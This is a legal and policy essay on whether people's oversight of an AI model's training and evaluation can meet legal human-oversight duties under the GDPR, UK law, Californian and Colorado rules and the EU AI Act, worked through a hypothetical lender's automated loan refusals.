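# Can oversight of a training process satisfy legal duties of human oversight?

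## What oversight of training is, and what human oversight laws are for

In law, human oversight means supervision of an automated system by people who can step in when something goes wrong. Legislators often require it where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. In their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty government policies that call for it. They observe that lawmakers tend to picture one person involved in one particular decision.

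Companies that build and use AI increasingly assign people to oversee a model before it goes into use, rather than to review its individual decisions. They write a specification (a statement of how the model should behave, used to train and test it), choose the data, supervise the training, run evaluations and commission audits. Training oversight here means all of this work. The question is whether it can satisfy a legal duty of human oversight when nobody reviews the individual decisions, and if it satisfies only part of the duty, which part.

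A hypothetical European lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications a day. An applicant fills in a form and shares her bank statements, a model estimates the probability that she will default, and a cut-off turns that estimate into a yes or a no. She gets the answer within seconds, and no employee has seen her file. If a loan officer needed ten minutes per file, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, or the work of some 208 full-time officers. The lender instead has a small team that trained the model and monitors its quality. Under the EU AI Act, this lender is both the provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service) and the deployer (whoever uses it under their own authority). A lender that bought its model would be only the deployer, and much of the control described below would belong to another firm.

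One applicant the system refuses is a nurse whose income fell for six months while she was on parental leave.

### Where people can control a model before use

People choose a system's design, select its training data, frame the question it answers and evaluate the results. As Crootof and colleagues put it, "It's humans all the way down." Whether this involvement satisfies a legal duty of human oversight depends on how much each person can change.

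Control begins with the specification. Someone at the lender has to decide whether the system should predict missed payments or profit, whether it may use an applicant's postcode, how it should treat a temporary fall in income, and which applications it should pass to a loan officer. A single sentence in the specification applies to every applicant at once, which is more than a reviewer of individual files can achieve. But the specification covers only the circumstances its writers thought of, and it has no effect until training or a hard-coded rule makes the system follow it.

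People then choose the records of past loans that the model learns from. They can drop a variable, correct mislabelled defaults or add more borrowers who took parental leave. But they cannot add repayment histories for the people the lender refused, because it has none. If its officers used to turn away applicants with interrupted incomes, the data contain little evidence that those applicants would have repaid.

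During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit the data and the objective. People set the objective, including how much worse it is to grant a bad loan than to refuse a good one, and they can stop a training run and start again. With a language model, they also rate sample answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely but does not guarantee it. Nobody at this stage decides what answer the nurse will get, and with a large model nobody can predict that answer without running her file.

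The lender could run such a test during evaluation. Testers can measure error rates on old applications that they kept out of training, compare the rates between groups, and submit pairs of files that differ only in a period of leave. They can learn a lot about common faults this way, but much less about rare ones. Suppose a fault affects one application in 5,000. A random test set of 5,000 files has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such case, yet at 10,000 decisions a day the fault would affect about two people a day, or 730 a year. Evaluation also changes nothing unless somebody acts on the results.

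That somebody is whoever decides whether to release the system. A manager or committee can refuse to launch it, restrict it to loans under €5,000, move the cut-off, or insist that every application near the cut-off go to a loan officer. No other stage gives people as much power over the whole system, but that power is blunt because the committee doesn't see any of the 10,000 individual decisions it can stop.

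An audit is a structured examination of the system or its records against stated criteria. An audit before release can delay the launch. Once the system is in use, an auditor who samples last month's refusals may find the nurse's file, and the lender can then reopen it and retrain the model. By then, weeks will have passed since the refusal, and she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

So at several points, people could have prevented the nurse from being refused by dealing with her type of case. But before the letter went out, no one who knew about her leave had to decide whether to approve or refuse her.

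### The positions a person can hold

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes three positions a human overseer can hold. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

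The words about the design cycle are the strongest support for training oversight in these definitions. But the definition joins its two halves with "and", so a lender whose staff revise the specification but never watch the live system meets only one half. The guidelines also call for more extensive testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight, which treats testing as compensation for limited oversight rather than a form of it. The guidelines are also ethical guidance and are not binding.

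"On the loop" in this sense is also too broad, because it covers both an engineer who rewrote the specification in March and an operator with her hand on a stop button. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead classify people's involvement by its causal role. It is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the constitutive person to a gate, as in a system that acts only once a human approves, and the corrective person to a switch, as in a system that gives a human thirty seconds to veto and otherwise goes ahead. Older scales of automation put these two systems at neighbouring levels, so Baum and Laux think the scales miss a change in kind.

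Requiring a person to approve each decision does not ensure that the person reviews it well. If the lender made an officer click "approve" on every file, the officer would be in the loop even if she never read one.

Corrective involvement can be synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a given output takes effect. The intervention need not be immediate. If the lender held all refusals until the evening and an officer went through them before they went out, that would still be synchronous. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews logs or samples afterwards and adjusts how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets constraints, authorisation limits or values before the system operates, which shapes the decisions it can make. These last two modes act on the process that produces decisions, so only a synchronous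 overseer can change the decision about the nurse.

Every design choice constrains later behaviour, so Baum and Laux need some way to stop "anticipatory" from swallowing the whole of engineering. Their test has three parts, and an activity must pass all of them:

1. It takes place while the provider's system is in operation, and it targets a live decision process.
2. It is oriented toward a specific deployment, not toward the system's behaviour in general.
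3. People can inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the constraints accordingly. Baum and Laux regard this part as the most crucial. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design.

Under this test, the lender's oversight of training passes when the team studies last month's refusals, notices what happens to people returning from leave, and rewrites the specification for this loan product. The team's work on the first version before launch fails the first part of the test, however careful it was, because the system was not yet in operation. If a lender buys a system already on the market, its own configuration work before first use can pass, because the provider's system is by then in operation. The test therefore gives more support to a compliance case based on continued work on training after launch than to one based on the original training run.

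Passing the test is not enough to make someone a human overseer. Baum and Laux also require the person to be systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks. They leave open whether a given case of anticipatory involvement meets these requirements. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) later defend the anticipatory mode for AI agents as a complement to intervention during operation, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. None of this binds a court, and Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the AI Act's terms.

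The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view on timing. It accepts that human oversight can occur before deployment, but its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) singles out real-time oversight as the kind that can matter most, because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. That document disclaims any legal interpretation, but Article 14 of the AI Act is binding and requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use.

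### What the person is there to do

Whether the lender's team can replace a loan officer depends on what purpose the loan officer was meant to serve. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely explain why they want a human in the loop, and they distinguish nine roles that the human might fill. The roles overlap, and some have nothing to do with improving decisions.

The most familiar role of human oversight is correcting errors, and training oversight has its strongest claim here. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires that often went unread and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The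 two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reviewers add. Still, testing the system on fifty old cases with known outcomes would have exposed a 93 per cent error rate before the agency took anybody's wages. Michigan settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination, which was an improvement but not the only remedy available.

Crootof and colleagues divide correction into fixing ordinary mistakes, fixing bias and adjusting for particular situations. The division matters for the lender because testing helps more with the first two. Testing reveals ordinary mistakes if they are common enough. It is also the best place to find bias against a group, since an officer reading one refusal cannot see that the system refuses women returning from leave twice as often as similar applicants. Their example of situational correction is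 a medical risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available, used on a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust a result that is right for patients in general but wrong for this one. Developers can write in the exceptions they foresee, but a person has to handle the others as they arise. The resilience role, in which a person acts as the backstop when the system breaks down, is much the same. Engineers can build an automatic shut-off for the failures they expect, but a person has to respond to the rest.

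A person may also be there to give reasons. Crootof and colleagues point out that this person needs insight into the decision but no power to change it. They add that someone who cannot follow the system's reasoning can only rationalise the decision afterwards. A lender could build in much of the explanation beforehand, by choosing a model whose outputs it can explain and arranging to send each refused applicant the actual grounds. Crootof and colleagues also report a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party. People choose the data well before anyone applies.

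The case for substituting training oversight for human oversight of decisions is weakest on dignity, though how weak depends on which dignity argument one accepts. On the strong version, a person facing a serious decision deserves a human decision-maker, because a machine judgment treats her as a bundle of data. Careful training cannot meet that objection. On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, human involvement matters because it allows attention to individual context and gives the person a chance to object and be heard. A right to contest the decision might then be enough, and training oversight could support that right, for example by making the grounds contestable, but the person would still need someone to contest the decision with.

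The person nearest a decision is often the wrong one to hold responsible. Blaming an officer for a bad decision is fair if she has the power, information and time to decide. If she has ten seconds per file and a target to meet, she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a liability sponge, taking the blame for people who designed or bought the system and were better placed to prevent the harm. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Signed specifications and release decisions would support this because they show who chose what, but they do not help where a statute makes a particular official answerable for each decision.

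The human may also serve in any of the four remaining roles. She may slow a system down, which engineers could also do with a rate limit. She may be there to keep her job, a purpose that oversight of training cannot serve. She may be an interface, explaining the result to the applicant over the phone whether or not she had any say in it. Or she may be a stand-in, present so that a regulator can show that something was done. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill this last role.

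### Five questions to ask of any duty

In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to define and document their oversight clearly, and to make it more formal and robust as the risk to individuals rises. An organisation that relies on training oversight first needs to know what the duty requires, and it can learn most of this by answering five questions.

1. **Who must oversee?** The duty may fall on the provider, the deployer, a public official or a person with stated qualifications. If it falls on a lender that bought its model, the vendor's careful training is at best evidence about the product.

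2. **What must they oversee?** It could be each decision, the process that generates decisions, or the model. Much depends on where one draws the boundary. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator: it has no human operator if the task is moving the car, and it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. The lender's system likewise looks fully automated if the process runs from application to answer, and less so if it includes the monthly revision of the cut-off.

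3. **When must they do it?** Some duties attach before release, some during operation, and some only once an affected person complains. A duty to intervene before an output takes effect rules out everything except synchronous oversight, at least for that output.

4. **With what powers?** Correcting an error takes authority to change the result, while explaining a result takes only access to its grounds. Formal authority can also be hollow. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients for opioid misuse, and the company behind it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor who overrules a high score nonetheless risks prosecution for overprescribing.

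5. **For what purpose?** If the text does not say, a reader may have to infer it. Crootof and colleagues did this with the 2021 draft of the AI Act, whose oversight rule aimed to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and they found a mixture of correction and dignity. A lender under a duty with mixed purposes could show convincingly that its training catches more errors than loan officers would, and still have said nothing about the part that concerns dignity.

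## Checking whether the law requires a person in each decision

The lender should first check Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data, which here is the lender. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary for a training firm, points out that Article 22 has no separate tiers for developers and users of a system. A lender that bought its model would still have to provide the human involvement itself.

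The refusal of the nurse's credit application is serious enough to fall under Article 22. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the article covers. The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition in principle. The lender therefore breaches Article 22 whenever it makes such a decision without a valid exception, even if no applicant complains.

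The lender could argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated, because its staff chose the data, set the objective and approved the release, but people do these things for every automated system. If design work counted as involvement in the decision, no decision would be solely automated, and Article 22 would not cover even the example in the preamble.

In joint guidelines from 2018 (WP251), the EU's data protection authorities said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight of the decision must be more than a token gesture, and the person overseeing it must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The decision is not solely automated if the system in effect makes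 a recommendation and a person weighs other factors before deciding.

The lender's training team fails this test. It has authority over the model, but nobody on it is responsible for changing the nurse's result. The team has studied the records of thousands of past borrowers but has never seen hers. Revising the cut-off every month doesn't meet the test either, because each revision affects only the next month's applicants.

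The test applies to each decision separately, so Article 22 can cover some of a system's decisions and not others. If the lender sends every application near the cut-off to an officer who really decides it, Article 22 covers only the remaining decisions.

### What the courts looked at

Courts have mostly examined what happened between the system's output and its effect on the person. The clearest example is the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay and sells this score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it decided nothing because the banks made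 the lending decisions.

The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, OQ would have to ask the bank to explain a score that the bank had not calculated and could not explain.

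Better control over SCHUFA's training would not have changed this result, because the ruling depended on how heavily banks relied on the score. It might have strengthened the case against the agency, since banks have more reason to follow a more accurate score. The ruling also affects a lender that buys its risk estimates. If the lender's officers nearly always follow them, the supplier's score can itself be the decision, and involving the officers won't necessarily take it outside Article 22.

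Control over training would have been more useful in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to when a decision is solely automated. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If Dun & Bradstreet believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

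A company can prepare for this duty during development by choosing a model whose results it can explain, keeping a record of each version, and building a tool that reruns a file with one fact changed. The lender could then tell the nurse that it would have approved her loan if her income had not fallen for those six months. But she is entitled to an explanation of her own result, which general documentation of how the lender trained its model doesn't provide. The ruling also concerns only explanation, and even a perfect explanation would not involve a person in the decision.

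In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered token human involvement in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It maintained that a specialist team of employees made the final decision, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal disagreed because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that they had spoken to the drivers. It considered the employees' part to be little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to tell drivers more about its automated assessments of them, which included a score for the probability of fraud.

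Better training might have made Uber's software flag fewer honest drivers, and some of those drivers would then have had nothing to sue over. But the finding on Article 22 would have been the same, because it depended on what employees did after the software flagged a driver. Uber could have changed the finding with evidence of what its reviewers read, whether they heard the driver, and whether they knew enough to disagree with the software.

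In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for deactivating drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one on the case, the Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because there was no human intervention at all. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing, and maintains that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

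Uber built and operated the system and applied it to its own drivers, so it had about as much control over the design as a company can have. Hennis concludes that a reviewer needs the authority to reach a different result, the reasons why the system flagged this particular person, and enough time and standing to disagree. Hennis adds that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can. But reviewers will rarely have good reason to overrule an accurate system, so a low rate of changed decisions should prompt the lender to look at how its officers work, but it doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping.

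### Where training oversight fits under an exception

Since the lender cannot have an officer decide every application, it needs an exception. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three. Solely automated decisions are lawful with the person's explicit consent, where they are necessary for a contract, or where EU or national law authorises them. The third exception matters mostly to public bodies, whose statutes come up later, so the lender would consider the first two.

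Under WP251, an automated decision is necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would effectively achieve the same goal. But the authorities accept that volume can matter. Their example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot realistically draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically. The lender could make a similar argument because it receives 10,000 applications a day, though a regulator could reply that the lender could automate approvals and send only refusals to officers.

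Consent has to be freely given, so applicants who refuse need another way to apply, presumably through an officer. If the lender turned them away, it would have trouble showing that those who agreed had a real choice.

The lender also must not base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data about health, unless the person explicitly consents or the law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest. Bank statements contain a lot of such data, for example payments to a clinic. Compliance here depends mostly on the people who control training, because they decide which inputs the model can use and test whether other inputs reveal the same information.

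If the lender relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires suitable safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under WP251, someone who can change the decision should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant supplies. So the nurse can explain that her income fell because she was on parental leave, and an officer has to consider it.

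Reviewing only contested refusals takes far less staff time than reviewing every file. Suppose the system refuses 3,000 applications a day, 2 per cent of those applicants contest the result, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 30 hours a day, which would occupy about four officers, compared with the 208 needed to review every file. The workload could be much higher if the lender made it easy to object, which it should.

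Training oversight is another safeguard. Under Recital 71, a controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that cause inaccuracies, minimise the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice listed these measures alongside the right to human intervention when it discussed what a national law authorising automated decisions would have to contain. WP251 recommends auditing algorithms and frequently checking data for bias.

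An officer who handles contested files could not do this work, because bias against a group rarely shows in a single file. So the lender needs its training team for legal as well as commercial reasons. But Article 22(3) includes human intervention among its minimum safeguards, and the lender cannot replace it with a lower error rate. Its training records would help show that it met the other safeguards, but they would not justify sending an automated reply to a nurse who asked for a person.

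### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would no longer be worded as a right and would instead list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this shifts Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The same three exceptions would remain, so the new wording may matter less than a change to the contract exception. Under the proposal, a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

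That would help the lender considerably, because it would no longer have to worry that its officers are capable of deciding loans.

Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious about the wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The June 2026 draft of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Its recitals kept the Commission's point about contracts and its proviso that, if several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one. The draft also kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

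The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

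In early December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies. According to a legal note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, regulators keep all their existing powers until the institutions agree on a final text. The lender should not plan on the easier contract exception yet. Even if the exception becomes law, it will make more automated decisions lawful, but the training team's work still won't count as human involvement in any of them.

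### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

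The words "in the taking of the decision" are a problem for a company that wants to rely on training oversight. It's hard to describe people who wrote the specification in March as taking part in a decision about an applicant in October, even though they were meaningfully involved in making the system. The reference to profiling is also a problem, because it concerns how much of the decision came from the model's prediction, however carefully people trained the model.

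British law nonetheless restricts the lender less. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, the lender no longer has to fit it into one of the three old exceptions. It may automate significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for processing the data and provides safeguards: telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether an officer's involvement is meaningful therefore matters less than it does in the EU. If it isn't, the lender has to provide the safeguards but doesn't have to stop automating the decisions.

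The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could count some form of control over the whole process as meaningful involvement, although that would fit poorly with the wording of the main test.

Companies tend to turn to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, for more detail, but they need to check which law each document explains. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, for instance, describes the former Article 22 and its exceptions. The ICO's longer guidance on AI and data protection also predates the Act, but its account of human review fits the new wording well. In it, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The ICO also advises organisations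 to plan for this review from the design phase, for instance by making the model's output easy to interpret. Training oversight used this way makes a reviewer more effective but doesn't replace one.

### Three American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the answer depends on the state and the sector. California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses that already use such technology have to comply by 1 January 2027. A business falls under them if it uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

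- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A member of the lender's training team would easily meet the first condition, and probably knows more about the output than any loan officer. She fails the second condition because she doesn't look at the output for the nurse or anything else about the nurse. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file also fails the second condition, and may fail the first.

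If nobody meets all three conditions, the business has to notify people before using the system, let them opt out, and give them information about how it was used on them. It can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. For some decisions about hiring, university admission, pay and the allocation of work, there is another way. The business need not offer an opt-out if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Evidence from testing can prove both, so here California does let good control over a system take the place of access to a person. The concession does not extend to loans. (Much of a lender's data is outside these rules anyway, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy.)

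California is stricter about health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer would still need a clinician for each such denial, however accurate its system was.

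The statute also regulates the tool itself. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and revise it to improve its accuracy. The tool must be open to inspection and must not base its determinations solely on data about groups. The legislature evidently thought that even if an insurer did all this properly, a clinician should still review the case of a patient facing a denial. The ban covers only denials, delays and changes, so an insurer can still use software to approve care quickly.

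Colorado has moved in the other direction, at least on what companies must do before a system is used. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and people could have appealed an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It focuses on notice, an explanation of adverse results, the correction of wrong data, and human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

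That last phrase gives a high-volume lender some room to argue about cost, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. For a lender that built its Colorado compliance around assessments before release, the law now requires less of that work, but applicants can still ask for a person to be involved. Colorado has changed the law often enough that companies should check the text in force before relying on any account of it.

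### Whether people are owed a human judgment

These laws would be easier to apply if legislators agreed on why a person should be involved. SB 1120 requires a clinician however accurate the tool is, which would be odd if the only aim were to reduce mistakes. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, links the article to human dignity and to protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision. That explains why the law would require a person, but leaves unclear what the person adds to the decision.

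Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that only human judgment can serve individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A model trained on past loans cannot do this, because it can only apply patterns from other people's records. If the lender added a variable for parental leave and retrained the model, the nurse would probably get a better result, but the model would still treat her like other people with similar records. The change would not help an applicant whose circumstances nobody had thought to record.

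Loan officers generalise too. An officer who has seen several people default after a career break may distrust the next one, perhaps without noticing. But Binns's argument depends only on officers being able to recognise that a fact matters even though no rule mentions it, and a person who listens to the nurse can do that. Whether officers do it often enough to justify their other errors is an empirical question. Binns also accepts that individual justice can conflict with other values, such as consistency. Two officers who treat each case on its merits may give different answers to applicants in the same position.

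Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers the reasons for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part in the decision, and the giving of reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. People's reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's, and an appeal to a human can introduce errors and prejudice as well as remove them. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that meets standards of accuracy, equality, privacy and fair process. A lender would satisfy that right largely through how it chooses data and tests and audits the system, so training oversight would become the main way to comply instead of a supporting safeguard.

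They disagree most about the unusual case. Suppose retraining cuts wrongful refusals from 200 a day to 100, and officers reviewing contested files would correct 20 of the remaining 100 while wrongly reversing 5 correct refusals. The retraining does far more good, as Huq would expect, but the officers still help some people whom the retraining did not. A right to contest is a reasonable way to get both benefits, although it favours applicants with the time and confidence to object. The case for Huq's view becomes much stronger if officers reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones, which can happen.

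Even then, the lender could not rely on Huq's argument as a defence under Article 22. The argument is a reason for a legislature to change the duty. The European, British and Californian rules on lending all still give applicants some way to reach a person or avoid the automated decision.

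## Applying the EU AI Act, which requires oversight while a system is in use

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the issue was whether a person took part in refusing the nurse. The EU AI Act treats the lender's system more like a product, and its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 even if the provider and the deployer have both met their oversight duties under the AI Act. They point out that the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan in SCHUFA, while the AI Act addresses only the design choices of the provider and the deployer.

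Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for credit assessment, but the rules for them have not started to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for credit, employment, education and several other uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The lender has about a year to prepare. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

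The lender may have longer to comply if its system is already running. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act reaches an older system only if its design later changes significantly. The draft dates from May and puts the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the original start date, so the lender should check the amended text of Article 111. A lender that oversees its system largely by retraining it should be careful, because a big enough revision could bring an old system under the Act.

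Adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a company intends a system, so it does not affect classification, and a high-risk system needs human oversight anyway. The type of human involvement can help a provider show that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which Article 6(3) may exempt. But a provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The lender's system decides applications from start to finish, so the exemption would not apply to it.

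These guidelines are not binding, and they deal only with classification. The Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. It also plans separate guidelines on how to comply. Until those appear, the lender has to work mostly from the wording of the Act.

### Building a system that people can oversee

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no change to this wording from the 2026 amendment.

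The Act requires developers to make oversight possible once the system is in use. The lender's lawyers could point to the words "designed and developed" and argue that the Act treats oversight as a job for developers, but that job does not replace oversight during use. Similarly, if a law required carmakers to build cars that a driver can steer, a car that steered itself well would still need a steering wheel to comply.

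The overseers also have to be people. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, argues that machines may support an overseer but cannot replace a person's own awareness of what the system is doing. On this view, the lender could train a second model to check the first one's refusals, and that might catch a lot of errors, but a person would still have to oversee the system.

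Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The other requirements in that part of the Act include risk management, data governance and accuracy, which are largely what the lender's training team works on. If retraining halves the number of wrongful refusals, that improvement counts towards those requirements. Oversight is meant above all for the applicants whom the system still wrongly refuses, since the retraining did not help them. The words "in particular" allow oversight to address other risks too, so the paragraph strongly suggests this division of labour but does not strictly require it.

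Paragraph 3 gives training oversight its strongest support in the text. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system before release, if technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So a provider may rely entirely on built-in measures. Recital 73 also supports training oversight. It calls, where appropriate, for constraints that the system cannot override. It also calls for people to be able to address a system's impacts "over the system's lifecycle", which includes development.

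*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the drafting history of human oversight back through the Commission's earlier papers. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission counted limits that developers impose at the design stage as a form of human oversight, such as one that makes the system hand a decision to a human in certain conditions.

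In that example, the lender could hard-code a rule that sends every application with a recent period of parental leave to a loan officer. The training team would write the rule in advance, and a loan officer would review the nurse's application, but nobody would review the applications the rule didn't flag. This looks like a built-in oversight measure in the Commission's sense. If the team instead retrained the model to give less weight to a temporary fall in income, the nurse might get her loan, but nobody would have gained any means of seeing or changing what the system does. Retraining would improve the product, but it's hard to see how it would count as oversight.

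In all the White Paper's other examples, a person acts on a live system by validating an output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, or watching the system with the ability to disable it. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament likewise listed safety by design and meaningful human oversight as separate things that high-risk systems need, though it accepted that a human in the loop is not always feasible.

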